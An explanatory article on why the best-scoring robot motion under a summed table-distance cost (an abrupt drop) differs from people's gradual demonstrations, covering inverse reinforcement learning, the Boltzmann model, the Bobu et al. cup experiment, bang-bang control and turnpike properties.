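# Why the best motion under a reward formula differs from how people move, and what that means for robots that learn from demonstrations

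## Background: how a robot's goal is written as a formula and learned from demonstrations

When people guide a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf down to a table and are told to keep the cup near the table, most lower it gradually. Engineers can write the same instruction as a formula, the sum of the cup's distances from the table over the whole motion. In the motion that scores best under this formula, the cup instead drops to the table at once and then travels just above the surface.

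*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reported this mismatch as one awkward case in a larger study of how robots learn from people. The mismatch affects both ways engineers use such formulas. In planning, they supply the formula and a program computes the best motion, so if that motion is odd, the robot moves oddly. In learning from demonstrations, people supply the motion and a program infers the formula, and the program can treat a sensible way of lowering a cup as a clumsy one.

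### Trajectories, features and costs

A trajectory represents a whole motion as a list of positions, called waypoints, at equal time steps. For a robot arm with seven joints, each waypoint consists of seven joint angles, from which a program can calculate where the hand and the cup are.

A much smaller example shows how the formulas work. The cup starts on a shelf 40 centimetres above a table, and we record its height above the table once a second, five times in all, in units of ten centimetres. Every trajectory starts at 4 and ends at 0, so only the three heights in between can vary. The abrupt drop is 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the gradual descent is 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. The late drop keeps the cup at shelf height until the last step, which gives 4, 4, 4, 4, 0.

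A feature is a number that a program computes from a trajectory to represent something people care about. Bobu and colleagues used three for the cup task. Their table feature adds up the cup's distance from the table over all waypoints. Their efficiency feature adds up squared speeds. Their laptop feature adds a penalty for each waypoint inside a sphere around a laptop on the table, with larger penalties for waypoints closer to the laptop.

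The cost of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features:

C(x) = θ · Φ(x) = θ₁Φ₁(x) + θ₂Φ₂(x) + …, where Φᵢ(x) = Σₜ φᵢ(xₜ).

Here x is the trajectory, φᵢ(xₜ) is what waypoint t contributes to feature i (calculating a speed also requires the previous waypoint), and θ is the list of weights, one per feature. Lower cost is better. Many researchers instead use reward, which is cost with the sign reversed, so the trajectory with the lowest cost has the highest reward.

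For the small cup example, the numbers come out as follows.

| Motion | Heights | Table feature | Efficiency feature | Cost with weight 1 on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt drop | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Gradual descent | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Late drop | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

If the table feature has weight 1 and efficiency has weight 0, the cost is the number in the table column, and the abrupt drop has the lowest cost because every waypoint high up adds to the total. With weight 1 on both, the gradual descent has the lowest cost of the three. Only the chosen features can affect the cost, and their weights determine how much each one does.

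Adding up a feature over time is an assumption about what people want. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form that combines a running cost, which accumulates at every moment, with a terminal cost, which depends only on when and where the motion ends. The cup formula has only a running cost. The start and the goal are separate conditions that every trajectory must meet.

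### What a trajectory optimiser does with a cost

A trajectory optimiser is a program that searches for the trajectory that scores best under the formula, among those that take the robot from the given start to the given goal within its joint limits and without collisions. A real motion passes through infinitely many positions. One common approach, which Gammelli and colleagues describe as "discretize-then-optimize", first divides the motion into time steps. This leaves a large but ordinary optimisation problem, in which the program chooses a finite list of numbers.

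Typically the program starts from an initial guess, such as a straight line between start and goal, and repeatedly shifts the waypoints to lower the cost. TrajOpt, the optimiser in the cup study, does this by solving a series of simpler, convex problems. Convex roughly means bowl-shaped, so any low point is the lowest one. The outcome depends on the initial guess. *TCBiRRT* (2026), a paper on two-armed space robots, lists this weakness alongside the speed and quality of such planners. An optimiser may therefore stop at a trajectory that no small change improves, even though one with a lower cost exists. Strictly, "optimum" means the trajectory with the best possible score, whether or not a given program finds it.

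Gammelli and colleagues illustrate such a search with a racing car that must minimise its lap time while staying on the track. The best solution lies at the edges of what is permitted, with the car at full throttle and steering at its physical limits. They remark that this is mathematically optimal but may not give a smooth or comfortable ride. The optimiser has solved the problem correctly, but the formula has no term for comfort, so a better optimiser would only find the same lap more reliably.

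### Working out the weights from demonstrations

Choosing features and weights by hand is hard, and showing a robot what to do is often easier. In the cup study, the arm's motors cancelled out its weight so that a person could move it freely by hand. The computer recorded the trajectory, and such a recording is called a demonstration.

A robot can use demonstrations in two main ways. In behaviour cloning, a program learns which action the person took in each situation and copies it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program looks for a reward or cost that would explain the person's motion, and the robot uses it to plan its own motions. Gammelli and colleagues compare the two using the example of driving across a city. A program trained by behaviour cloning has learned to turn right at a particular junction and may fail at a junction the expert never visited. A program that has learned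 the expert's preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can choose sensible routes through unfamiliar streets.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Masked IRL, a recent method included in the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), combines demonstrations with language. It uses a language model to pick out which aspects of the scene matter for the task.

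Many different rewards fit the same demonstrations, so the problem has no unique answer. In the extreme case, all the weights are zero. Every trajectory then gets the same reward, so every demonstration is optimal even though the program has learned nothing from it.

One way around this is to stop trying to recover the true weights. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a robot can perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the robot's behaviour produces almost the same feature totals as the expert's, then both earn almost the same reward, whatever the weights are. More exactly, if the two vectors of feature totals are within a distance ε of each other and the weight vector has length at most 1, the rewards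 differ by at most ε. This guarantee holds only if what the expert cares about really is a weighted sum of the features on the robot's list.

### The Boltzmann model and its confidence parameter

Ng and Russell's statement of the problem takes the observed behaviour to be optimal, and people who push a heavy, unfamiliar arm through the air are seldom optimal by any formula. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the strict assumption with a probabilistic one. Their method considers all the ways of assigning probabilities to trajectories that reproduce the average feature totals of the demonstrations, and selects the one that is otherwise as random as possible. For a robot whose motions involve no chance, the result has a simple exponential form. With costs in place of rewards, and with an extra number β, it reads

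P(x) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Z, or in short P(x) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(x)).

Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible trajectories, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people choose trajectories at random, with higher-reward ones exponentially more likely. Nobody can compute Z exactly for a real robot arm, so programs approximate it, for instance with a sample of trajectories.

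The number β, here called confidence, measures how strongly people favour low-cost trajectories. At β = 0, all trajectories are equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the lowest-cost trajectory, and in the limit the person always chooses it. In the cup example, suppose that the abrupt drop, the gradual descent and the late drop are the only possible motions, and that only the table feature counts, with weight 1. Their costs are then 4, 10 and 16.

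| β | Abrupt drop | Gradual descent | Late drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |

The relative likelihood of two motions depends on the difference in their costs. The abrupt drop has a cost 6 lower than the gradual descent, so it is exp(6β) times as likely, which is about 1.8 times at β = 0.1 and about 400 times at β = 1. No positive value of β makes the gradual descent the most likely motion. The model can account for people who stray from the optimum at random, but it fits poorly when most people share a habit that leads away from the optimum.

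Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret a demonstration in this model as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown. Nobody lists these options, so the robot's designers have to assume what they were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption may lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. They also derive the formula by assuming that the person settles for a good enough result, one that on average falls short of the best reward by some margin. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

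A program searches for the weights θ that make the recorded demonstrations most probable. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the current form of the rule, which adjusts the weights in the direction of the demonstrations' feature totals minus the totals the model predicts under its present weights. If the weights are written as penalties and people keep the cup closer to the table than the model predicts, the program raises the penalty on distance from the table. It repeats these adjustments until the totals agree.

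Doubling every weight in θ and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so β and θ cannot be estimated separately from the data alone. Bobu and colleagues require the weight vector θ to have length 1 so that values of β can be compared across different hypotheses about θ. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights and treat a low value as a sign that none of the available formulas accounts for what the person did.

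It is uncertain how well Boltzmann models describe people. Jeon and colleagues point out that psychologists and economists use them widely, but *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) identifies the mismatch between the model and actual human behaviour as a bottleneck for programs that let robots and people work together.

### The wish, the formula and the demonstration

The cup problem involves three things that are easy to confuse: a wish, such as "keep the cup near the table"; the formula an engineer writes to express it; and the motion a person shows when asked to act on the wish.

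The wish is the least definite of these. It doesn't specify how near is near enough, whether the cup should get there as soon as possible, or whether it may move suddenly on the way. Bobu and colleagues represent what the person wants by a cost C*, which can rank trajectories in any order. The robot has no access to C*, only to the costs C_θ that its designers can build from a short list of features, and there may be no choice of weights that brings C_θ close to C*. Misspecification is the case where no setting of the robot's formulas, or of its model of people, matches the person, and a lack of suitable weights is its main form.

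An engineer can know exactly what they want a robot to do and still write a reward formula that doesn't capture it. Jeon and colleagues, following earlier work, therefore treat a written reward only as evidence of the reward the person intended.

Demonstrations can also fail to show what a person wants, because the person's motion also depends on habit, the strength and reach of the human arm, and how awkward the robot is to move. In the study by Bobu and colleagues, two of the twelve participants brought the cup too close to the laptop even though they were clearly told to keep it away.

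When roboticists call a demonstration suboptimal, they usually mean that it scores worse under a formula than another motion would. The gradual descent is suboptimal in this sense because its cost is 10, while the abrupt drop's is 4. These costs don't show whether the gradual descent is also a poor way to keep a cup near a table, because that depends on what the person wants.

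## The cup experiment: twelve people and a robot arm

The mismatch between the best-scoring motion and the way people lower a cup appeared in a study by Bobu and colleagues that had a different aim, which was to detect when none of a robot's formulas can account for what a person shows it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) covered physical corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving, and in 2020 they added full demonstrations. Keeping the cup near the table was one of four demonstration cases, and comparing it with the other three shows what is unusual about it.

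### The task and the three formulas

Twelve people each practised moving a JACO, a seven-jointed robot arm, by hand before the recordings began. They then guided the arm, which held a cup of coffee, from the upper shelf of a cupboard to a point just above a table, passing across a laptop. In *beta adaptive pHRI*, the code the researchers released, the arm moves itself to the start position and stays there until the person takes over. Afterwards the software displays the recording and gives the option to save it, so a botched attempt could be discarded.

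Each time, the researchers told participants what to prioritize, such as staying away from the laptop so that no coffee would spill on it. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) give the reason for staying near the table in *LESS is More*, a companion study with the same type of arm and also twelve people. They asked participants to keep the arm's hand close to the table so that the mug wouldn't break if it slipped. The instruction doesn't mention speed, and by that reasoning a lower hand is safer at every moment of the motion.

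After collecting the demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues gave the learning program the same three features in all four cases:

- Efficiency: Φ_E(x) = Σₜ (‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ / Δt)²
- Table: Φ_T(x) = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x_table‖
- Laptop: Φ_L(x) = Σₜ max{0, L − ‖xₜ − x_laptop‖}

Here Δt is the time between waypoints, the double bars stand for length or distance, and L is the radius of the sphere around the laptop. If L were 30 centimetres, a waypoint 20 centimetres from the laptop's centre would add 10 to the total, and one 35 centimetres away would add nothing.

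The weights follow the same order, so (0, 1, 0) means that only distance from the table counts. The researchers allowed no negative weights, partly because of their trajectory optimiser's limits, so the program could not learn a preference for keeping the cup far from the table.

### Inferring the weights and the confidence together

To infer θ and β together, the program keeps a table of probabilities, called a belief, with one entry for each pair of values on a fixed list.

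To make the list, Bobu and colleagues let each of the three weights be 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 27 combinations. They dropped the all-zero combination, which is useless, and rescaled the other 26 to length 1. This merges combinations that differ only in size, such as (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and leaves 19. For β they used nine values: 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The belief therefore has 19 × 9 = 171 entries, each with a probability of a little under 0.6% before the first demonstration.

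For each demonstration x, the program multiplies every entry by the probability that the Boltzmann model gives x under those weights and that confidence. It then rescales the entries so that they add up to one:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) · b(θ, β), where b is the belief before the demonstration and b′ the belief after it.

Suppose that in the small cup example only the table feature counts, and the only possible motions are the abrupt drop, the gradual descent and the late drop. Suppose also that the program initially gives β = 0.1 and β = 1 a probability of 50% each. If the person shows the abrupt drop, the probability of β = 1 rises to 65%. If the person shows the gradual descent, it falls below 1%, because a person with β = 1 would almost never move like that.

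A low β also makes the weights harder to identify, because every set of weights gives a demonstration about the same probability when β is near zero. A demonstration that fits none of the 19 options therefore leaves the belief spread across all of them and concentrated on the lowest values of β. The researchers treat this pattern as the sign of misspecification.

To approximate Z, the sum over all possible trajectories in the Boltzmann model, Bobu and colleagues used 1,500 trajectories. They drew weights at random and had TrajOpt compute a good motion for each draw. They concede that they can't justify this sampling theoretically, but they found that it works well in practice. The program therefore compares each person's motion only with motions that an optimiser produced, not with other ordinary human ways of lowering a cup.

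The sample matters because the Boltzmann model counts every alternative separately. If the sample contains many motions similar to the demonstration, they inflate Z and the demonstration becomes weaker evidence. People don't seem to choose this way. In an online experiment for *LESS is More*, Bobu and colleagues offered 37 people one route to the left of an obstacle and three similar routes to the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% would go left, but 41% did.

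The researchers also tested how much the choice of sampled trajectories affects what a robot learns from the arm demonstrations. For one table demonstration, two samples of 100 trajectories gave the same most probable weights but different levels of certainty. When the researchers pooled all twelve laptop demonstrations, the disagreement between samples shrank towards zero as the samples grew to 1,000 trajectories. A sample of 1,500 is probably enough to avoid large disagreements, at least for pooled demonstrations.

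Before using the full set of human demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues tested the method on computed ones. Given a motion that TrajOpt computed to minimise the table feature alone, the method put most of the probability on the weights (0, 1, 0) at the highest available confidence, 100. They also computed a motion that kept the cup away from the person's body, a distance that none of the three features measures. For this motion, the method spread the probability almost evenly over the weights, at the lowest confidence.

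### The laptop and the body

People found the laptop task easy. Ten of the twelve demonstrations, each taken alone, gave high confidence in the correct weights, (0, 0, 1). The formula makes this task easier because every path that stays outside the sphere gets a perfect score of zero.

The other two demonstrations came too close to the laptop, and they affected the pooled result. For one good demonstration that the paper examines in detail, the belief peaked at β = 100. For all twelve together, it peaked at about β = 1, but with more of the probability concentrated at the peak. The pooled data therefore left less doubt about the weights but indicated that people follow them only loosely.

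In the next case, the researchers asked participants to keep the robot's hand away from their body so that coffee wouldn't spill on their clothes. The program had no feature for this. As with the computed motion, a single demonstration left the program's belief spread over all the weights at low confidence, and pooling all twelve moved even more probability to the lowest values of β. The researchers had hoped for this result, since none of the 19 options was right.

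The method did less well when Bobu and colleagues repeated the body task with the person in a different place. Some of the paths that avoided the body now also stayed well away from the laptop. The program inferred from one such path, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues describe it as a clear limitation that the program can mistake a missing feature for one on its list when the two happen to be correlated.

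Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their body. The paper analyses one such demonstration, which gave low confidence in everything on the list. This is slightly surprising, because the list included efficiency and a short path might have counted as efficient. The detour around the body, or the uneven speed of an arm moved by hand, may have made the efficiency score too poor. Confidence stayed low when all twelve demonstrations were pooled, though the laptop weights came out somewhat ahead.

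### The table

The table feature was on the program's list, so the table demonstrations should have produced high confidence in the correct weights, as the laptop demonstrations did. A single table demonstration often failed to do this.

TrajOpt's motion for the table feature lowered the hand immediately, while most participants lowered it gradually, which Bobu and colleagues describe as smoother and more natural. From one participant's demonstration, the program produced a belief with several modest peaks at weights that strongly favour the table feature, but no peak stood out. When the program used all twelve demonstrations, the belief settled on (0, 1, 0) with reasonably high confidence. The researchers attribute this to the extra data resolving the noise in single demonstrations.

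It's hard to tell how typical the blurred belief was. The paper counts how many laptop demonstrations the program explained well, but gives no such count for the table and doesn't say how many people "most" refers to. It also includes a real table demonstration from which the program did identify (0, 1, 0), though with less confidence than from the computed motion. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020), a short summary of the work, also reports that confidence varied between single demonstrations, even when the robot had the relevant feature.

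The experiment had only twelve people doing one task with one arm, a small basis for a claim about how people move. Researchers still use the set-up. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has a JACO arm carrying a fragile cup that might slip, and defines the table feature as the height of the hand above the surface. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), twelve participants gave demonstrations that the researchers scored on the table feature and three others. But its two tasks focused on the laptop and the person, so it didn't repeat the test in which the table was the only priority.

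The pooled result also needs careful interpretation, because Bobu and colleagues call (0, 1, 0) correct only in the sense that it matches the instruction they gave. They had no independent way to tell what quantity, if any, the participants were minimizing. Under the same weights, the best motion is to descend immediately, but most participants didn't move that way.

The grid of weights is also coarse. If efficiency and the table both have nonzero weights, efficiency's weight is at least half the table's. Suppose people strongly wanted the cup near the table and disliked sudden movement a tenth as strongly. The grid has no entry for this, and (0, 1, 0) might have been the closest one available.

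Bobu and colleagues discuss the table case when discussing feature engineering, the design of features by hand. They compare it with other quantities that people would find hard to demonstrate, such as the total energy of a system. They call the immediate descent a "mathematical optimum" that does not necessarily match people's idea of the best behaviour for the task. They write that the human demonstrations therefore "appear noisy and suboptimal with respect to the robot's model".

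Next to the plots of the table results, though, they give a different explanation for the blurred belief, which is that people find it difficult to give a good demonstration. If people understood the task in their own way, they may have wanted exactly the gradual descent, but if they had trouble giving a good demonstration, they may have wanted something closer to the immediate descent. Bobu's doctoral dissertation, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2023), repeats both explanations almost word for word.

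Asking the participants might have helped to separate the two, for example by showing them both motions and recording which one they preferred, but the study reports no such question. The inferred confidence can't separate them either. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a cost that lacks something people care about from a Boltzmann model that wrongly describes how people choose their motions.

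## Why a sum of distances is minimised by an abrupt drop

The immediate descent that TrajOpt computed for the table feature was not a quirk of the program. It follows from simple arithmetic, which a slightly larger version of the cup example makes easy to check. The shelf is now 0.6 metres above the table, the motion ends on the table, and there are 11 waypoints, so the motion takes ten equal time steps. The cost is the sum of the heights in metres:

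C = h₀ + h₁ + … + h₁₀, where h₀ = 0.6, h₁₀ = 0 and no height is below 0.

Height stands in for distance to the table, which it equals as long as the cup is above the tabletop. If the formula instead measured distance to one fixed point on the table, sideways distance would also add to the sum, and the best motion would go quickly sideways as well as down.

### One waypoint at a time

The program can choose nine heights, h₁ to h₉. Each appears in only one term of the sum, and no term contains two of them. Lowering h₄ by a centimetre therefore reduces the sum by a centimetre whatever h₃ and h₅ are, so the program can find the best value of each height separately. That value is always 0, which leaves only the fixed starting height, for a total of 0.6.

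Any other penalty that grows with height would lead to the same motion, provided it is a sum of separate terms, one for each waypoint. A term that links neighbouring waypoints, such as a penalty on speed, could change the best motion, because it would penalise the drop from a high h₀ to a low h₁.

Real arms have speed limits, which also link neighbouring waypoints, but as a constraint rather than a cost. Suppose the cup can move at most 0.2 metres per step. It can be no lower than 0.4 metres after one step and 0.2 after two, and it can reach the table after three. A single motion reaches all these minimum heights, so it is the best one, with a cost of 1.2. With a stricter limit of 0.1 metres per step, the descent takes six steps and the cost is 2.1, but the cup still sets off at once and moves as fast as it can. The gradual descent becomes the best motion only when the limit is 0.06 metres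 per step, because the cup must then move at full speed throughout to arrive in time.

The end point has a similar effect. If the goal were 0.4 metres above the table and the limit 0.2 metres per step, the cup would go down to the table in three steps, stay there, and climb to the goal in the last two. Its distances from the table would add up to 1.8, compared with 5.5 for an even descent from 0.6 to 0.4. Few people would carry a cup from one shelf to a slightly lower one by way of the table.

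With the goal back on the table, the costs compare as follows.

| Motion | Heights in metres | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt drop | 0.6, then 0 ten times | 0.6 |
| Drop limited to 0.2 m per step | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, then 0 eight times | 1.2 |
| Gradual descent | 0.6, 0.54, 0.48, and so on down to 0.06, 0 | 3.3 |
| S-shaped descent | 0.6, 0.59, 0.56, 0.50, 0.41, 0.30, 0.19, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01, 0 | 3.3 |
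| Late drop | 0.6 ten times, then 0 | 6.0 |

The S-shaped descent starts gently, moves fastest in the middle and slows down before the table, much as people's hands do. It has the same sum of distances as the evenly paced descent because both are symmetric. In each motion, the first and last heights add up to 0.6, as do the second and second-to-last, and so on. The five pairs add up to 3.0, and the middle waypoint adds 0.3, for a total of 3.3.

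Any other motion with this symmetry also scores 3.3, including one that stays at shelf height for five waypoints, passes through 0.3 and is on the table for the last five. Symmetry isn't necessary, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. Smoothness therefore has no effect on the score, and shuffling the nine middle heights of the gradual descent so that the cup jumps up and down all the way also gives 3.3.

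So the formula doesn't favour abruptness as such. It favours being low early, and an abrupt drop is the quickest way to get low.

### Why the size of the time step matters

Because the waypoints are equally spaced in time, the sum depends on how long the cup stays high as well as how high it is. By contrast, according to the survey *Motion planning in high-dimensional spaces* (2018), the obstacle cost in CHOMP, another trajectory optimiser, is a line integral along the path, so it doesn't depend on how fast the arm moves. If the table feature worked this way, moving the cup straight down would have the same cost at any speed, and the feature would not favour a fast descent.

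With equal time steps and no speed limit, the abrupt drop gets faster as the steps get shorter. If the whole motion takes ten seconds, the cup falls 0.6 metres in the first second. With 101 waypoints over the same ten seconds, it falls 0.6 metres in a tenth of a second, a speed of 6 metres per second.

In continuous time, no best motion exists. A steady descent that lasts τ seconds has a total penalty of 0.3τ, so halving the time always halves the penalty, but the cup can't arrive in zero time. Liberzon's textbook on optimal control gives a nearly identical example, in which a point must travel from 0 to 1 as quickly as possible with no limit on its speed. The travel time can be arbitrarily short but never zero, so there is no optimum.

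The problem has a solution only because the length of the time step or the capacity of the motors limits the speed. Bobu and colleagues describe their TrajOpt trajectories as dynamically feasible, meaning the arm could carry them out. The descent they call "immediate" is therefore closer to the speed-limited drop than to a one-step fall.

### Full speed, then stop

In control theory, a control is anything a program can set from moment to moment, such as a speed or a motor force. It is bang-bang if it only ever takes its extreme values. In *On the "Bang-Bang" Control Problem*, Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross (1955) studied how to bring a system to rest in the shortest time. Their system obeys linear equations and settles down when left alone, and a force of limited size acts on each of its n components. They proved that there is always a fastest solution in which every force stays at full strength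 in one direction or the other. Engineers had already been relying on this result by intuition. If the system's characteristic roots, which describe how it settles, are also real, distinct and negative, no force has to reverse more than n − 1 times.

The reasoning behind this theorem carries over to the cup, but the theorem itself doesn't, because its goal is minimum time rather than a small sum of heights, and a cup in a robot's hand doesn't settle onto the table by itself. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) sets out the conditions for a broader class of problems. The control has upper and lower limits, it enters the equations of motion linearly, and the score depends only on the state of the system, not on the control itself. The benefit of a control u at time t is then σ(t) · u, where σ(t) is a number that doesn't depend on u. A straight line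 over an interval is highest at one end, so the best u is at its upper limit when σ(t) is positive and at its lower limit when σ(t) is negative.

For the cup, σ measures how much an extra centimetre of descent now reduces the sum of distances. Suppose the cup is three steps from the table at full speed. If it descends an extra centimetre now, it stays a centimetre lower for about three steps, which reduces the sum by about three centimetres. Two extra centimetres reduce it by about twice as much, so an intermediate speed is never best. The reduction per centimetre shrinks as the cup approaches the table and reaches zero when it arrives.

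From then on σ stays at zero. *Lecture Note for Bounded Controls in Continuous-Time and Control of Several Variables* (2026) explains that when σ is zero over a whole interval, called a singular arc, the usual first-order condition doesn't determine the control. Here the cup should stay where it is, since moving up would only increase the sum of distances. Strictly speaking, the best motion is bang-bang until the cup touches down and singular afterwards.

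The table feature meets these conditions because Bobu and colleagues leave the control out of the cost function. They assume that a person giving a demonstration cares mainly about the positions the arm passes through, not the actions needed to get it there. The efficiency feature does depend on speed, but its weight is zero in (0, 1, 0). According to Seyde and colleagues, a penalty proportional to the size of the control would add a third option, switching the control off, while a penalty on its square generally leads to intermediate values.

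They derived all this for continuous time. The underlying theorem needs further assumptions to apply to motions made of discrete steps, although they found short steps a good enough approximation. The waypoint-by-waypoint argument avoids this gap because it uses discrete steps from the start.

An older line of work in economics comes closest to the cup problem. Sethi (1977), in *Nearest feasible paths in optimal control problems*, studied problems over infinite time with one state and one control, such as a cup's height and its vertical speed. Under suitable conditions, when the best path has a steady level to aim for, it stays as near to that level as the limits allow. This result is in general false unless a permitted control can hold the system at that level. The cup meets this requirement because the table can hold it up. Hartl and Feichtinger (1987), in *A new sufficient condition for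 most rapid approach paths*, gave a counterexample showing that some earlier versions of such theorems were incomplete, and added a condition that repairs them.

### When the control is a force

A robot's motors produce forces, so it is more realistic for the program to control acceleration than speed. In the best motion, the cup accelerates downwards as hard as possible for the first half of the drop and brakes as hard as possible for the second half, so that it arrives at rest. The cup still gets down as early as it can, but its acceleration now jumps instead of its speed.

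The best motion can be much stranger when the instruction is to keep the hand near a certain height in mid-air, where no tabletop stops it from overshooting. Liberzon discusses a family of problems in which the program controls acceleration, must bring the system to rest at a target, and minimises the sum over time of the distance from the target raised to a power ν. When ν is below about 0.35, the best control switches at most once. Above that, it switches between its two extremes infinitely often, at ever shorter intervals, before the system comes to rest. A plain sum of distances has ν = 1, well above the threshold. A planner with a finite number of time steps can't switch infinitely often, but its best motion may still rock back and forth.

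Minimising time alone doesn't guarantee bang-bang motion. For linear systems with a separate limit on each control, Liberzon shows that every fastest solution is bang-bang if each control could steer the whole system alone, and calls this condition quite strong. Without that condition, at least one fastest solution is still bang-bang. For nonlinear systems, there may be no bang-bang fastest solution. In one of Liberzon's examples, the state is (x₁, x₂), x₁ changes at the rate x₂² − 1, and the control sets how fast x₂ changes. The fastest way to get from (1, 0) to (0, 0) is to keep the control at zero, because moving x₂ away from zero slows x₁ down. Robot arms are nonlinear, so the general theory makes extreme controls likely for them but doesn't guarantee them.

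Experiments suggest that this tendency is strong in practice. Seyde and colleagues trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. In most tasks, the reward depended only on the robot's state. The programs could apply any force between the limits, but on several tasks, including a walking figure and a four-legged robot, they mostly used forces at or near the extremes. When the researchers allowed only the two extreme values for each motor, performance generally stayed competitive. In a task where a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it, with a penalty for using force, the trained program used extreme forces for the swing and almost none for balancing, which is close to the cup's pattern of full speed followed by rest.

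### Why longer motions spend more time at the table

If the motion lasted 101 waypoints instead of 11, with the same time step and a limit of 0.2 metres per step, the best descent would still take three steps and cost 1.2. The cup would just spend longer on the table. A gradual descent stretched over all 101 waypoints would cost 30.3. The longer a person takes over an even descent, the worse it scores compared with the three-step drop.

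Control theorists call this the turnpike property, after the American word for a toll road. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) traces the name to a 1958 economics book by Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow, which compares long-run growth to a long journey on which it is best to take the fast road, "even if this means adding a little mileage at either end". In a control problem, the fast road is the best steady state, the one with the lowest penalty among those where the system can stay indefinitely. For the cup, that state is resting on the table.

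Faulwasser and Grüne's definition for motions made of time steps requires that, for any tolerance ε, there is a limit on how many steps the optimal motion spends farther than ε from the best steady state. This limit must be the same for every motion length and every starting point considered. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the speed-limited drop has three waypoints outside the tolerance, whether the motion has 11 waypoints or 101. The gradual descent has 10 of its 11 waypoints outside the tolerance in the shorter motion and 92 of 101 in the longer one.

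A full turnpike motion has an approach, a long middle stretch and sometimes a departure. The departure appears when the end conditions don't match the steady state, as with the goal 0.4 metres above the table. If the motion is too short, it may never reach the steady state. For example, if a cup has four steps of at most 0.2 metres each to travel between two shelves, both 0.6 metres high, it can only descend to a height of 0.2 metres before it has to climb again.

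The turnpike property also requires that the system can reach the best steady state, at least approximately, and that no other way of running it indefinitely has a lower average cost. Faulwasser and Grüne describe a sufficient condition called strict dissipativity. Roughly, it means that moving away from the steady state must cause a loss that outweighs any temporary advantage.

The main example is a fishery, where the state is the density of fish and the control is the fishing rate. If the cost is linear in the fishing rate, the best plan uses only three rates: zero, the maximum, and the rate that holds the fish at their best density. If the cost contains squared terms instead, the fishing rate varies smoothly, but the plan still heads for a steady density and stays near it, so the turnpike property doesn't depend on bang-bang control.

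Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove an exact bound for linear systems with squared costs on both state and control:

‖x(t) − x̄‖ ≤ C (‖x₀ − x̄‖ + ‖x₁ − x̄‖) (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)))

Here x̄ is the best steady state, x₀ and x₁ are the start and the goal, T is the duration, and C and ν (unrelated to the power above) are positive constants that don't depend on T or the end points. The first exponential shrinks after the start and the second grows towards the end, so the system stays very close to x̄ in between. The theorem requires that the control can steer the system to any state, that both costs are strictly positive away from their targets, and that T is long enough.

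The table feature adds up plain distances, which this theorem doesn't cover. Gugat, Schuster and Zuazua (2020), in *The Finite-Time Turnpike Phenomenon for Optimal Control Problems*, studied objectives that combine an unsquared distance with a penalty for using the control. In one example, the system starts at a distance of 1 from its target, and the distance has weight γ. If γ = 1 and the whole motion lasts at least about 1.3 units of time, the best motion reaches the target after exactly one unit and stays there. With larger weights, it arrives sooner. For more general systems, they require that the control can bring the system to the target in a finite time and hold it there, and that the weight on distance is large enough.

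So penalising effort doesn't by itself spread the descent over all the available time. If distance from the table is weighted heavily enough and the motion is long enough, the cup still comes down early and stays down.

### Abrupt, degenerate and non-unique optima

Calling the abrupt drop "degenerate" is ambiguous, because the word can refer to several faults. An optimum is abrupt if most of the change happens in a small part of the available time. It is degenerate, in the sense used here, if it lies at a corner or on a constraint, so that a limit determines it rather than a balance between competing terms. It is non-unique if other motions have the same best score.

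The abrupt drop has the first two faults. The cup moves only at the start, and it stops descending only because the table blocks it. If the tabletop were 5 centimetres lower, and the formula still penalised height, the cup would go 5 centimetres lower. Doubling the weight on height would not change the motion.

Neither fault, abruptness or degeneracy, implies the other. With squared costs on height and speed and a large weight on height, the cup drops quickly and then levels off just above the table. This motion is abrupt, but it need not reach any limit, because the two costs balance. Under a speed limit of 0.06 metres per step, the gradual descent is degenerate because it runs at the limit throughout, but it is not abrupt.

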